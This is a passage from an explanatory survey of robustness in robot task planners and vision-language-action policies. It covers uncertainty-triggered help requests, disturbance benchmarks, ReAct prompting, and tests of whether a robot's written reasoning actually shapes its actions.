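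A robot that asked about everything would be tiresome, so a planner needs a way to detect when it is uncertain. KnowNo, a 2023 system by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. The language model first writes several possible next steps as multiple-choice options, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The system then reads the probability the model assigns to each option.

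These probabilities can't be taken at face value, since a model that gives an option 0.6 may be right much more or less than 60% of the time. Developers therefore collect calibration examples, which are requests with known correct answers, and score each one:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct option

With *N* examples and an acceptable error rate ε, the method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score *q* at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks for help otherwise.

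Suppose the model gave the correct option these probabilities in nine examples: 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. The developers accept an error rate of 20%, so they take the score at position ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, which is 0.60. The robot then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.40.

Suppose a user asks for the banana on a plate, but there is no plate. The robot keeps only the options that the model gives a score of at least 0.40. If the bowl gets 0.48 and the tray 0.42, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If the bowl gets 0.85 and the tray 0.08, only the bowl remains and the robot uses it. The robot also asks if no option reaches 0.40.

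The 80% figure comes from ranking the new request's score among the scores of the nine examples. If the new request is of the same kind as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. In eight of them, the score is no higher than 0.60, so the robot keeps the correct option.

The guarantee applies to the average over requests rather than to each request, and it covers only the choice of step, so the arm may still drop the banana. It also depends on new requests resembling the calibration examples. If every example came from a well-stocked kitchen, the 80% guarantee may not hold in a kitchen with no plates. Developers who want a robot to handle missing objects would have to include such scenes in the calibration. They also need access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

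### An occupied microwave or a dirty cloth

An object can be where the planner expects and still be unusable. In *ADAPT*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) study this problem with DynAfford, a set of simulated household tasks. In about half of them, something the robot needs is already in use, left over from earlier use or dirty, and the instruction doesn't mention the problem. For "Put cloth into the drawer", the robot succeeds only if it cleans a dirty cloth first. That rule reflects the designers' idea of common sense, but a user might want the dirty cloth put in the drawer as it is.

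The researchers propose ADAPT, an add-on for existing planners. Before the robot acts on a type of object known to cause such problems, a vision-language model compares the current camera image with one reference picture of a usable example and one of an unusable example. If the object looks unusable, ADAPT postpones the action and a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting for the microwave or cleaning the cloth. The robot then resumes the action.

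In one task, a robot had to microwave an egg, but the microwave was occupied. Without ADAPT, the robot tried to open it, failed, and then turned right and left until the run ended after 797 steps, although the microwave had since become free. With ADAPT, it waited and finished in 206 steps.

The table gives success rates in rooms that were not in the training data.

| Planner | All objects usable | All usable, with ADAPT | Some unusable | Some unusable, with ADAPT |
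|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILM | 16.7% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| CAPEAM | 37.1% | 38.2% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| LLM-Planner | 4.8% | – | 0.0% | – |
| SayCan | 0.0% | – | 0.0% | – |

Only LLM-Planner and SayCan use a large language model to choose the steps. Both did so badly even with usable objects that their zeros in the fourth column give almost no evidence of how they handle unusable ones. The researchers tested ADAPT only with FILM and CAPEAM, planners trained on household tasks, and gave CAPEAM the correct subgoals.

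Chen and colleagues report that ADAPT raised FILM's overall success in these rooms by 73%, from 9.3% to 16.2%. FILM succeeded on 68 more of the 995 tasks, but 24 of those additional successes came from tasks in which every object was usable. They describe ADAPT as active only when an object is unusable, so it is unclear why success on the other tasks improved. In familiar rooms, FILM's success with usable objects fell from 13.6% to 10.7% when ADAPT was added.

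Recognising the problem seems harder than solving it. In a separate comparison, a simple rule that received the true state of every object from the simulator succeeded in 46% of tasks, compared with 28% for ADAPT and 6% for CAPEAM alone. These rates are much higher than those in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only their order is informative. ADAPT's image checker was right about 75% of the time overall and 96% of the time for microwaves. When the researchers used GPT-4o as the checker instead, CAPEAM's success with unusable objects in unfamiliar rooms stayed at 1.4%.

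The checker can also create problems. In one run, the microwave was usable but only half of it was in view. The checker misidentified a dishwasher as the microwave and had the robot wait before trying to open the dishwasher.

### Objects that move during the task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 action policies, with no separate planner, on eight LIBERO tasks. It applied 22 static shifts and 20 runtime shifts to objects, cameras, motor commands, the robot's position and the wording of the instruction. Runtime shifts lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average, with a range from 16.7 to 32.5. Static shifts lowered it by about 32 points, but the two sets contain different changes, so this doesn't show that static shifts are harder in general.

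| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 97.1% | 93.3% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Average of 20 runtime shifts | 64.6% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 81.8% |
| Target moves as the arm approaches | 5.4% | 50.4% | 20.7% | 52.5% |
| Destination moves after the grasp | 24.3% | 76.9% | 17.3% | 29.2% |
| Something blocks the destination | 17.6% | 19.8% | 17.6% | 96.7% |
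| Obstacle appears on the path | 16.8% | 21.1% | 18.3% | 92.5% |
| Object falls within reach | 18.3% | 65.3% | 38.2% | 1.3% |
| Instruction reworded midway | 95.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 96.7% |

Policy rankings change when runs are disturbed. Fast-WAM beat π0.5 in undisturbed runs but did worse than π0.5 under runtime shifts. LingBot-VA had the best average of all 17 policies but almost never retrieved a dropped object, which π0.5 did about two-thirds of the time. Because an average depends heavily on which disturbances the designers include, a developer would do better to look at results for the disturbances a particular robot is likely to face.

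LingBot-VA did far better than the other 16 policies when the destination was blocked. None of the others scored above 24%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. LingBot-VA is a WAM, so it predicts how the scene will change, but Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy are WAMs too, so this can't be the whole reason.

The timing of a change also affects success. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the destination moved before the task began and 29.2% when it moved after the grasp. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the change came before the task and 60.8% when it came during the task. This agrees with Pakdamansavoji's finding that late changes to the view do less harm.

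### When the camera image freezes

The same researchers tested whether five of the policies use new images after a runtime shift. In some runs the image stopped updating just before the disturbance and stayed fixed for about an eighth of the policy's usual number of decisions. The researchers then calculated

feedback gain = (*S*₁,live − *S*₁,freeze) − (*S*₀,live − *S*₀,freeze)

where *S*₁ is the success rate with the disturbance and *S*₀ the rate without it. The average gain was negative for all five policies, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT.

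It would be easy to conclude that the policies did better with the stale image, but the formula doesn't measure that. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and none with frozen ones. Without the disturbance, it succeeded in 97.1% and 45.6%. Its gain is therefore

(5.4 − 0.0) − (97.1 − 45.6) = 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1

even though the live image was better in both conditions. A negative result means only that live images added fewer points than in an undisturbed run. A policy that nearly always fails after a disturbance has few successes for a frozen image to take away, so it will tend to get a negative score whatever it does with its images.

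The success rates themselves are easier to interpret. Each cell gives the rate with live images first and with frozen images second.

| Policy | All 20 shifts | Obstacle on the path | Camera moves | Camera drops out | Object falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65% / 33% | 17% / 14% | 38% / 21% | 57% / 41% | 18% / 1% |
| π0.5 | 74% / 70% | 21% / 41% | 16% / 39% | 66% / 84% | 65% / 19% |
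| Anchor-Align | 62% / 58% | 14% / 26% | 12% / 19% | 39% / 58% | 22% / 13% |
| Fast-WAM | 70% / 67% | 18% / 36% | 17% / 31% | 90% / 91% | 38% / 19% |
| Cosmos Policy | 72% / 73% | 9% / 50% | 76% / 86% | 81% / 90% | 33% / 4% |

Across all the shifts, live images helped four policies and made almost no difference to Cosmos Policy. But when an obstacle appeared or the camera moved or dropped out, four of the five policies did better with the stale image, sometimes by a wide margin.

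This makes sense for the two camera problems because the objects have not moved. An old image of them is still accurate, while the live image is misleading or missing. In another part of the study, the robot replayed motor commands from an undisturbed run without using the camera. After a camera movement, this succeeded 91% to 99% of the time for four of the policies, so their failures with live images came from how they reacted to the new view. A robot that could detect a faulty camera and briefly rely on its last good image would probably do better.

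The result with the obstacle is harder to explain, since the obstacle is physically there whether or not the policy sees it. Replaying the old commands succeeded at most 17% of the time, so the obstacle does block the usual path. The sight of an unfamiliar object may disrupt the policy more than the object itself does. Or the freeze may change the arm's movement, so that the arm is in a better position when the live image returns. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

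Giving the policies new images more often did not reliably help either. On five of the runtime shifts, average success was 21.6% when the policies carried out a whole action chunk before getting a new image, 24.1% when they carried out half, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth. Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy did better with more frequent images, but Anchor-Align did worse. *LIBERO-Recover* had found a more consistent benefit from shorter chunks.

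### Waiting, and disturbances in combination

Pausing the arm after a runtime shift raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies, to nearly their undisturbed level. Many of the disturbances had probably ended by the time the arm moved again, so pausing may help less when a disturbance lasts. π0.5 succeeded in 17.5% of runs when an obstacle was there from the start, but in 91.3% when one appeared midway and the arm paused, and a pause alone shouldn't make a lasting obstacle so much easier to avoid.

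Waiting makes sense only when the problem will pass, as with the occupied microwave, so a planner that suggests waiting needs a time limit and another plan. Pausing can also lower performance, as when OpenVLA-OFT's average fell from 65% to 49%.

The researchers also combined disturbances and concluded that robustness to single changes does not carry over to several at once. In their most striking example, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time when the opening for the object was tighter and 92.5% when the object was a different colour, but only 12.5% when both changed. If the two changes acted independently, it would be expected to succeed about 65% of the time.

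All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on this combination, although their scores differ a lot elsewhere. There were eight tasks, and a policy that always succeeds at one and never at the other seven scores exactly 12.5%. The scores suggest the combination made seven of the tasks nearly impossible, perhaps through an error in how the simulator merged the changes. Other pairs of disturbances give better evidence. When the destination moved and the object also fell, π0.5 succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 76.9% and 65.3% when each disturbance occurred alone.

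### Planners that receive faulty information

A planner with no camera of its own depends on other components for information about the scene. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) presents a way to search for the errors that affect a planner most. Chakraborty and Pohovey's team is separate from the *HEAL* researchers.

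Their main example is a language model driving a simulated car on a highway. The model receives a text description of nearby cars' positions, speeds, accelerations and lanes, and chooses whether to merge left, merge right, accelerate, decelerate or do nothing. The researchers could remove one of the four kinds of sensor reading or add noise. They could also change the prompt without changing the facts, by shuffling the details, removing worked examples, or switching between cautious and aggressive driving instructions.

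In a first test, they made such changes by hand and counted how often the model's decision changed. DeepSeek-R1 14B was more consistent than Llama 3.2 3B. A changed decision isn't always a mistake, though, since a driver who suddenly loses information about other cars' speeds has good reason to slow down.

Trying every combination by hand takes too long. With two driving styles, 15 ways to keep at least one kind of reading, and three further changes that are either on or off, there are 2 × 15 × 2³ = 240 versions of each prompt. Collecting five answers to each version in 20 traffic situations would take 24,000 model calls. The researchers used adaptive stress testing, in which a search program learns which changes cause the most trouble and concentrates on those. The program freezes the traffic at one moment, applies one change at a time, and collects several answers after each.

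One measure of trouble is how much the answers vary, expressed as entropy:

*H* = −Σ (*C**a*/*N*) log(*C**a*/*N*), scaled to lie between 0 and 1

Here *Cₐ* is the number of times the model chose action *a* in *N* answers. With five answers, *H* is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if they are all different. If the model chooses "do nothing" three times, "accelerate" once and "merge left" once, *H* is about 0.59. The search program's reward is the increase in *H* after each change, so a change that moves the model from five identical answers to this mixture gives a reward of about 0.59.

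A model that gives the same dangerous answer five times would score 0, so the researchers also ran the search with a measure that can find crashes, based on the simulator's reward for safe, fast driving. Both searches look for the worst cases, so their results don't show how often a planner fails in ordinary use.

On their project website, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues report that more capable models such as Qwen produced unsafe or inconsistent decisions less often than Llama and Dolphin. Each model also behaved in its own way, so developers can't assume that test results for one model apply to another. All of these models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

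Larger and newer models also handle disturbances unevenly. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of language-model agents on a changing map, with one kind of disturbance at a time. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell sharply when a small or moderate part of the map's structure was hidden, while Gemini 3 Pro's held up and even improved at intermediate levels. Suddenly moving the agent every 10 steps gave GPT-5.2 near-perfect accuracy, perhaps because it saw more of the map, but some less extreme schedules lowered its score. More disturbance does not always worsen performance, so a test at a single strength could be misleading. These agents did not control robots, so the results apply only to planning.

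### Training on disturbances

If policies fail because they have never seen an obstacle or a moved plate, developers can add such cases to the training data. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with disturbances and 800 ordinary ones. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1% on tasks that were left out of the fine-tuning but had the same five types of disturbance.

More than two-thirds of that gain came from obstacles on the path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% after training on 160 demonstrations with obstacles. Success under camera shifts rose much less, from 8.1% to 20.8%. The policy can evidently learn to go around an obstacle from a modest number of examples, but the test doesn't show whether it could handle a type of disturbance missing from its training.

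Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Supervision*, applied the same idea to a planner. Their system, DynamicEnvPlan, uses three components to produce training examples in a simulated household. A planner based on GPT-5.4 proposes the next skill, with reasons. A second component then disturbs the task. It may change the scene, for example by closing a cabinet or moving an object, or it may make a skill fail or undo a completed step. A third component, with access to the simulator's true state, approves the planner's proposal or replaces it with a better one.

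The researchers used the approved and corrected steps to train a much smaller planner, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They trained it first on ordinary task runs, then on successful runs that included disturbances. During testing, the planner had no access to the true state and no help from the correcting component.

They used 104 combinations of a task and a scene: 73 for training, 10 for validation and 21 for the final test. Some test combinations had a new task, a new scene or both. With disturbances switched on, success in the test rose from 7 of the 21 combinations (33.3%) before training to 16 (76.2%) after it. The Wilson intervals for these rates are 17% to 55% and 55% to 89%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

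However, the comparison doesn't isolate robustness. The first stage of training also taught the planner which skills it could use and how to read its record of the scene, both of which would help in an undisturbed kitchen too. Undisturbed runs before and after training would help separate this general improvement from any gain in robustness.

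## Whether reasoning in words makes robots more robust

Written reasoning might help a planner or a VLA recover from a failed step or adapt to a changed request, but it might instead have little to do with what the robot does next. Researchers make three claims about such reasoning, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning raises success | The same system with and without reasoning, on the same tasks |
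| The action depends on the reasoning | A change to the text alone that changes the action |
| The reasoning states the real grounds of the action | Changes to a stated reason, and to the fact behind it, that alter the action as the text implies |

Suppose a robot writes "the apple is already on the plate, so I will pick up the banana". If robots that write such sentences complete more tasks, reasoning raises success. If a researcher replaces "banana" with "soup can" and the arm goes to the can, the action depends on the reasoning. But the robot may always pick up the banana second, wherever the apple is. The sentence would then be true but not the reason for the movement. A researcher could test this by taking the apple off the plate and checking whether both the text and the action change.

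Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Training a policy to write explanations might improve it even if it later does not use them, and a policy whose actions closely follow its own text will do worse when the text is wrong.

### ReAct and the examples in its prompt

ReAct's alternation of thoughts and actions became a standard way to run planners. Researchers often test it in ALFWorld, a household simulated entirely in text. The planner types commands such as "go to cabinet 1", and the program replies with what is there. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning it, after heating it, or after cooling it, examining an object under a lamp, and putting away two objects.

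If the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet, the planner might first write that spray bottles are often in cabinets and that it will check the cabinets one by one. Writing a thought changes nothing in the house, and the program replies "OK". The planner then opens cabinets until it finds the bottle, writes that it should now take the bottle, and takes it. The standard prompt begins with two solved examples of the same type as the new task.

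Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, varied these examples to find out which part of the method matters. The two GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks in each condition, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus attempted 60.

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
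| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts contain nothing about the task | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| One example from another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Moving all the thoughts to the start helped the three GPT models, so their success did not depend on alternating thought and action. Empty thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models, and GPT-4 did better with them. But every model's performance fell sharply when neither example matched the task. Verma and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the examples' similarity to the task, and that the models imitate the examples instead of reasoning.

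The results for Claude, the strongest of the four models, fit this conclusion less well. With empty thoughts, its successes fell from 34 to 18 out of 60, a drop that chance would rarely produce, so the content of its thoughts seems to have mattered.

The collapse in the last row also has a simpler explanation, at least in part, because the mismatched examples for heating tasks never included the command for heating. Both showed only how to put an object somewhere, and a planner can reason well and still not guess the exact command a program accepts. Missing commands can't explain every drop, because GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, which needs the same commands. The study also had no version without thoughts, so it doesn't show whether thoughts make a planner more or less dependent on its examples.

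### Planners with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the test of mismatched examples with models from 2025 or 2026. Many newer experiments avoid the problem by matching the example to the task, as *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) does. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) describes a ReAct-style planner with no solved examples, but its prompt lists the available commands at every turn. Such a list helps considerably, changing success rates in ALFWorld and a similar simulation by roughly 10 to 20%, according to *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025).

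Newer models can still fail because their commands are in the wrong form. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), ReAct with the large model Qwen3-235B completed 96% of the simplest tasks but only 38% of tasks that involved cooling an object. The researchers could not report ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 because the models kept repeating commands that ALFWorld did not recognise.

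In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison with a planner that writes no thoughts. They ran four models on the same 134 ALFWorld tasks.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

ReAct's thoughts raised success for every model. They also caused some failures, since even GPT-4o completed a few tasks without thoughts but failed the same tasks with them.

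The researchers traced this to the influence of each thought on the next action. In one task, the planner had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. Without a thought, Llama 3.1 8B gave "heat" a high probability but also gave some to putting the apple down or walking away. A sensible thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, and a wrong thought shifted it towards unsuitable ones. Over all the tasks, thoughts reduced the average entropy of the choice, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, from 1.23 to 0.30. The probability became more concentrated whether or not the thought was right. This is good evidence that a planner's actions depend on its reasoning.

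ReAct's thoughts mostly concern the next action, while ReflAct prompts the planner to describe its current situation in relation to the goal. In one run, a planner looking for a bar of soap had taken a soap bottle from a cabinet and put it back. After a ReAct thought, it returned to the same cabinet and got stuck in a loop. When it instead wrote about what it had found and what it still needed, it searched elsewhere and succeeded.

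Reasoning matters after a failed step because the ALFWorld simulator returns only "Nothing happens", without giving a cause. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a model trained by imitation that tried to put a cloth in a cabinet, failed, and repeated the command more than 30 times. Another model, with extra training in judging which actions are better, also repeated a failed command at first, but then identified the cause and corrected its action. These are single runs of different tasks, so they illustrate the benefit but don't measure it.

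### What reasoning adds to a VLA

A VLA that reasons has to turn its words into motor commands, which is harder than choosing the next text command. DeepThinkVLA, built from an existing VLA called π0-FAST, writes a short reasoning chain before each chunk of ten actions.

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepThinkVLA* that reasoning in words helps only under two conditions. The model must generate words one after another but all the numbers in an action chunk at once. Training must also reward the reasoning and the motion jointly for completing the task, because a model that only imitates written examples of reasoning may learn their style without learning to use the reasoning.

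The evidence for the condition about generation comes from the original π0-FAST, which generates everything in sequence. Adding reasoning lowered its LIBERO score from 85.5% to 81.3% and made it four times slower. DeepThinkVLA's mixed method scored 96.8%.

To test the condition about training, the researchers restricted how the robot's joints could move, so that carrying out familiar plans required unfamiliar movements. They also ran DeepThinkVLA with the words of its reasoning masked by placeholders.

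| Model | Reasoning | Ordinary LIBERO | Restricted joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5% | 53.9% |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Written | 96.8% | 64.8% |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Masked | 96.4% | 60.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reward for success | Written | 97.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reward for success | Masked | 96.5% | 68.8% |

Yin and colleagues point out that the imitation-only model lost 32.0 points under the restriction, about as many as π0-FAST, which does not reason. The rewarded model lost 24.4. They conclude that reasoning learned by imitation did not influence how the robot adapted, and that the reward made reasoning useful.

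The masked runs don't support that conclusion. When joints were restricted, written reasoning added 4.3 points for the imitation-only model and 3.8 points for the model also trained with a reward. The reward improved the policy by about 8 points whether or not the reasoning was visible, so it seems to have improved the robot's movements in general rather than its use of the text.

Another comparison gives better evidence that reasoning raises success. The researchers retrained the model without reasoning but with the same action decoder and reward, and it scored 93.8% on ordinary LIBERO, against 97.0% for the full model. The gains from reasoning were largest on LIBERO-Goal (4.6 points) and LIBERO-Long (6.0 points). But the full model still scored 96.5% with its reasoning masked, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning to reason during training, and only half a point from writing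 the reasoning while the robot works. Masking also makes the model about eight times faster.

On LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered scenes and instructions, DeepThinkVLA scored 79.0% and π0-FAST scored 61.6%. This gap is harder to attribute to reasoning because the two models also have different decoders. The same problem affects an example of recovery in the paper. After dropping some butter, DeepThinkVLA wrote that the butter still had to go into the basket and grasped it again, while π0-FAST repeated a failed grasp until the run ended.

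### Putting different reasoning into the robot

If a VLA acts on its reasoning, a person could correct the robot by editing the text. Trinh and colleagues summarise an early test of this idea from the 2024 work on embodied chain-of-thought. When researchers used human feedback to rewrite the reasoning once per run, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. This shows that text can guide the arm, but not that the robot's own reasoning is useful, because the person added information the robot lacked.

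Trinh and colleagues separated the instruction from the reasoning in DeepThinkVLA. They used LIBERO-Goal, where the robot can identify its task only from the instruction, and replaced object names with others, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They compared four conditions.

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
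| Correct | The policy's own, with wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | The chain it would write for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

A wrong instruction lowered success by 85.8 points when the policy reasoned from it. Restoring the correct reasoning while leaving the instruction wrong reduced the drop to 38.0 points, so the reasoning only partly made up for the wrong instruction. When the instruction was correct, wrong reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points.

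The recovery varied a lot between tasks. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, while success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10.0%. All ten tasks improved, which is strong evidence that this policy's actions depend on its reasoning.

It is less clear from the experiment why restoring the correct chain of reasoning helps. Doing so also removes a wrong chain, and the researchers did not test a wrong instruction with no reasoning. The restored chain also names the goal, for example by ending with "Turn the knob on the stove," so it may work as a second copy of the instruction. In that case, a single sentence stating the goal might help as much as a description of the scene.

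Which object a wrong chain names may also matter. The researchers watched five runs in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the chain named something else. The robot succeeded in the three runs where the named object was not in the scene. In the other two, the chain named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot acted on the cream cheese. Five runs can only suggest a pattern, but a wrong chain may do more harm when the object it names is in the scene.

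### Correct reasoning without more success

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected DeepThinkVLA's reasoning while it was writing. Their system, TRUST, is a separate model that takes in the camera images and the unfinished text and estimates whether the finished reasoning will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten likeliest next words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words):

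new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × (score − average score))

The score is the log-odds that the reasoning will turn out correct if the model chooses that word, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives probability 0.7 to writing that the robot is "holding" the pot and 0.3 to writing that it is "above" it, with scores of −0.1 and 0.1. With β at 10, the weights become 0.7 × e⁻¹ = 0.26 and 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82, so the probability of "above" rises to about 0.76.

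TRUST made the reasoning much more accurate, as judged by Claude Opus 5. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of suitable action choices rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success on LIBERO-Plus barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 runs, because the correction fixed 68 failed runs but made 77 successful ones fail.

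The researchers then replaced the reasoning directly, always with a correct instruction, and repeated the same 100 runs with each replacement.

| Reasoning given to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Own reasoning with wrong object identities | 87% |
| Own reasoning with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

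None of these differences is statistically significant. The text still had some effect on the robot, because between 19% and 27% of the altered chunks had different gripper commands from the original run, but these changes had no clear relation to the new text's meaning.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies used DeepThinkVLA, and much of the difference in their results comes from the instructions they gave the robot. In one study, correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong and the reasoning was the only remaining source of the goal. Karnik and colleagues found that gibberish reasoning did no harm, but they always gave the correct instruction, so correct reasoning had little to add.

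The most comparable runs are therefore those in which the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong object. In an earlier set of runs, Trinh and colleagues found that wrong names lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but only 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals more of the task. Karnik and colleagues divided their large test almost evenly among the four suites. If their 100 runs had the same mix, the expected loss based on the earlier figures would be about 8 points.

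They measured a gain of 1 point, with a confidence interval from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7. The predicted loss is slightly outside that range, so the mix of suites explains most of the difference but perhaps not all of it. The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in every chain, while Karnik and colleagues edited a chain only if it contained a claim of the relevant kind.

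The results for meaningless text are harder to reconcile. When Yin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with random content, average success fell from 96.8% to 85.1%, and success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 60.2%. A loss that large is incompatible with the 90% that Karnik and colleagues measured with gibberish, unless few of their runs came from LIBERO-Goal. Trinh and colleagues found that random words did less damage than wrong object names, which is closer to Karnik and colleagues' result. The effect may depend on how the researchers made the random text, and scores for each suite would help settle the question.

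The studies agree that leaving out the reasoning does almost no harm when the instruction is correct. Their results also fit a policy that relies mostly on the image and the instruction, and uses the objects named in its reasoning when the image and instruction leave the goal uncertain. These results come from only one model, and others weigh the instruction and the reasoning differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which GraspVLA's instruction and reasoning described different tasks. The policy completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

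### When the motion departs from the plan

A correct plan helps little if the robot's arm doesn't follow it. Karnik and colleagues searched DeepThinkVLA's reasoning for statements that it would grasp or release something, then measured the gripper's movement over the next ten actions. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in the rest.

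The 9.0% figure probably makes the gap look worse than it is. A robot that writes "grasp the pot" may need more than ten actions to reach it, and one already holding the pot does not need to close its gripper further. But it is harder to explain why the gripper moved the wrong way more often than the right way.

With TRUST, the share of matching movements rose to 14.0%. The arm may have followed the corrected text more closely, or the corrected text may have better described what the arm was going to do anyway. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the gripper moved about as often as before and task success did not improve.

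*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in a VLA based on π0. On familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from its movements. In one example, it wrote that it would pick up the soup but took the cream cheese.

Their remedy is to check the predicted result of a movement before the robot makes it. The VLA writes the next step of its plan and generates ten possible action sequences for it. A simulator predicts how each would end, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence whose predicted image matches the step.

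Suppose 40% of the policy's sequences would achieve the written step, and the checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 sequences, it would accept 36 good ones and 6 bad ones, so an accepted sequence has an 86% chance of achieving the step, compared with 40% without the checker. Checking can't help if the policy can't generate a good sequence.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on changed requests and scenes. It succeeded more than 91% of the time when instructions were reworded or objects were described differently. Rewording the instructions reduced the success of plain π0, which writes no plans, by 12%, while the reasoning version performed well even without the checks. The checks mattered most when the researchers changed the background and camera viewpoint. The full method succeeded only 45% of the time in that test, but this was over 17 points better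 than the next-best method.

Reasoning also helped with new combinations of familiar tasks. For example, a policy trained to put A and B in a basket, and separately to put C there, might be asked to put A and C in the basket. Plain π0 stayed near 15% on such tasks however much training data it had. The reasoning version improved with more data, and the checks added as much as 15 points. Some of reasoning's apparent benefit may come from longer training, though, since the reasoning version took about 20 hours to train and plain π0 about 6.

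The tests also favour the method because the predictions came from the same simulator that ran the tasks. On a real robot, a learned model or a digital copy of the scene would have to predict the outcomes and would sometimes be wrong. The researchers also report that GPT-4o misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object, and makes mistakes when something blocks the view. Checking ten sequences adds about a third of a second to each decision. Like a success detector, the checker can't detect a mistake in the plan itself.

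### Evidence from driving

Models that drive cars can respond to their reasoning more reliably. Karnik and colleagues also applied TRUST to Alpamayo 1.5, which writes a short explanation before it plans a path. In simulation, correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult scenes, collisions fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). Over all 888 scenes, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. The result may not carry over to robot arms, because a driving decision such as "stop" corresponds fairly directly to a change in speed, while "grasp the pot" leaves most of the movement unspecified.

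Even in driving, the text doesn't determine the action. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that in 84.3% of ordinary clips, Alpamayo's explanation was enough to predict whether the planned path ended in a stop. Yet 36.9% of the clips had word-for-word the same explanation as a clip with the opposite outcome.

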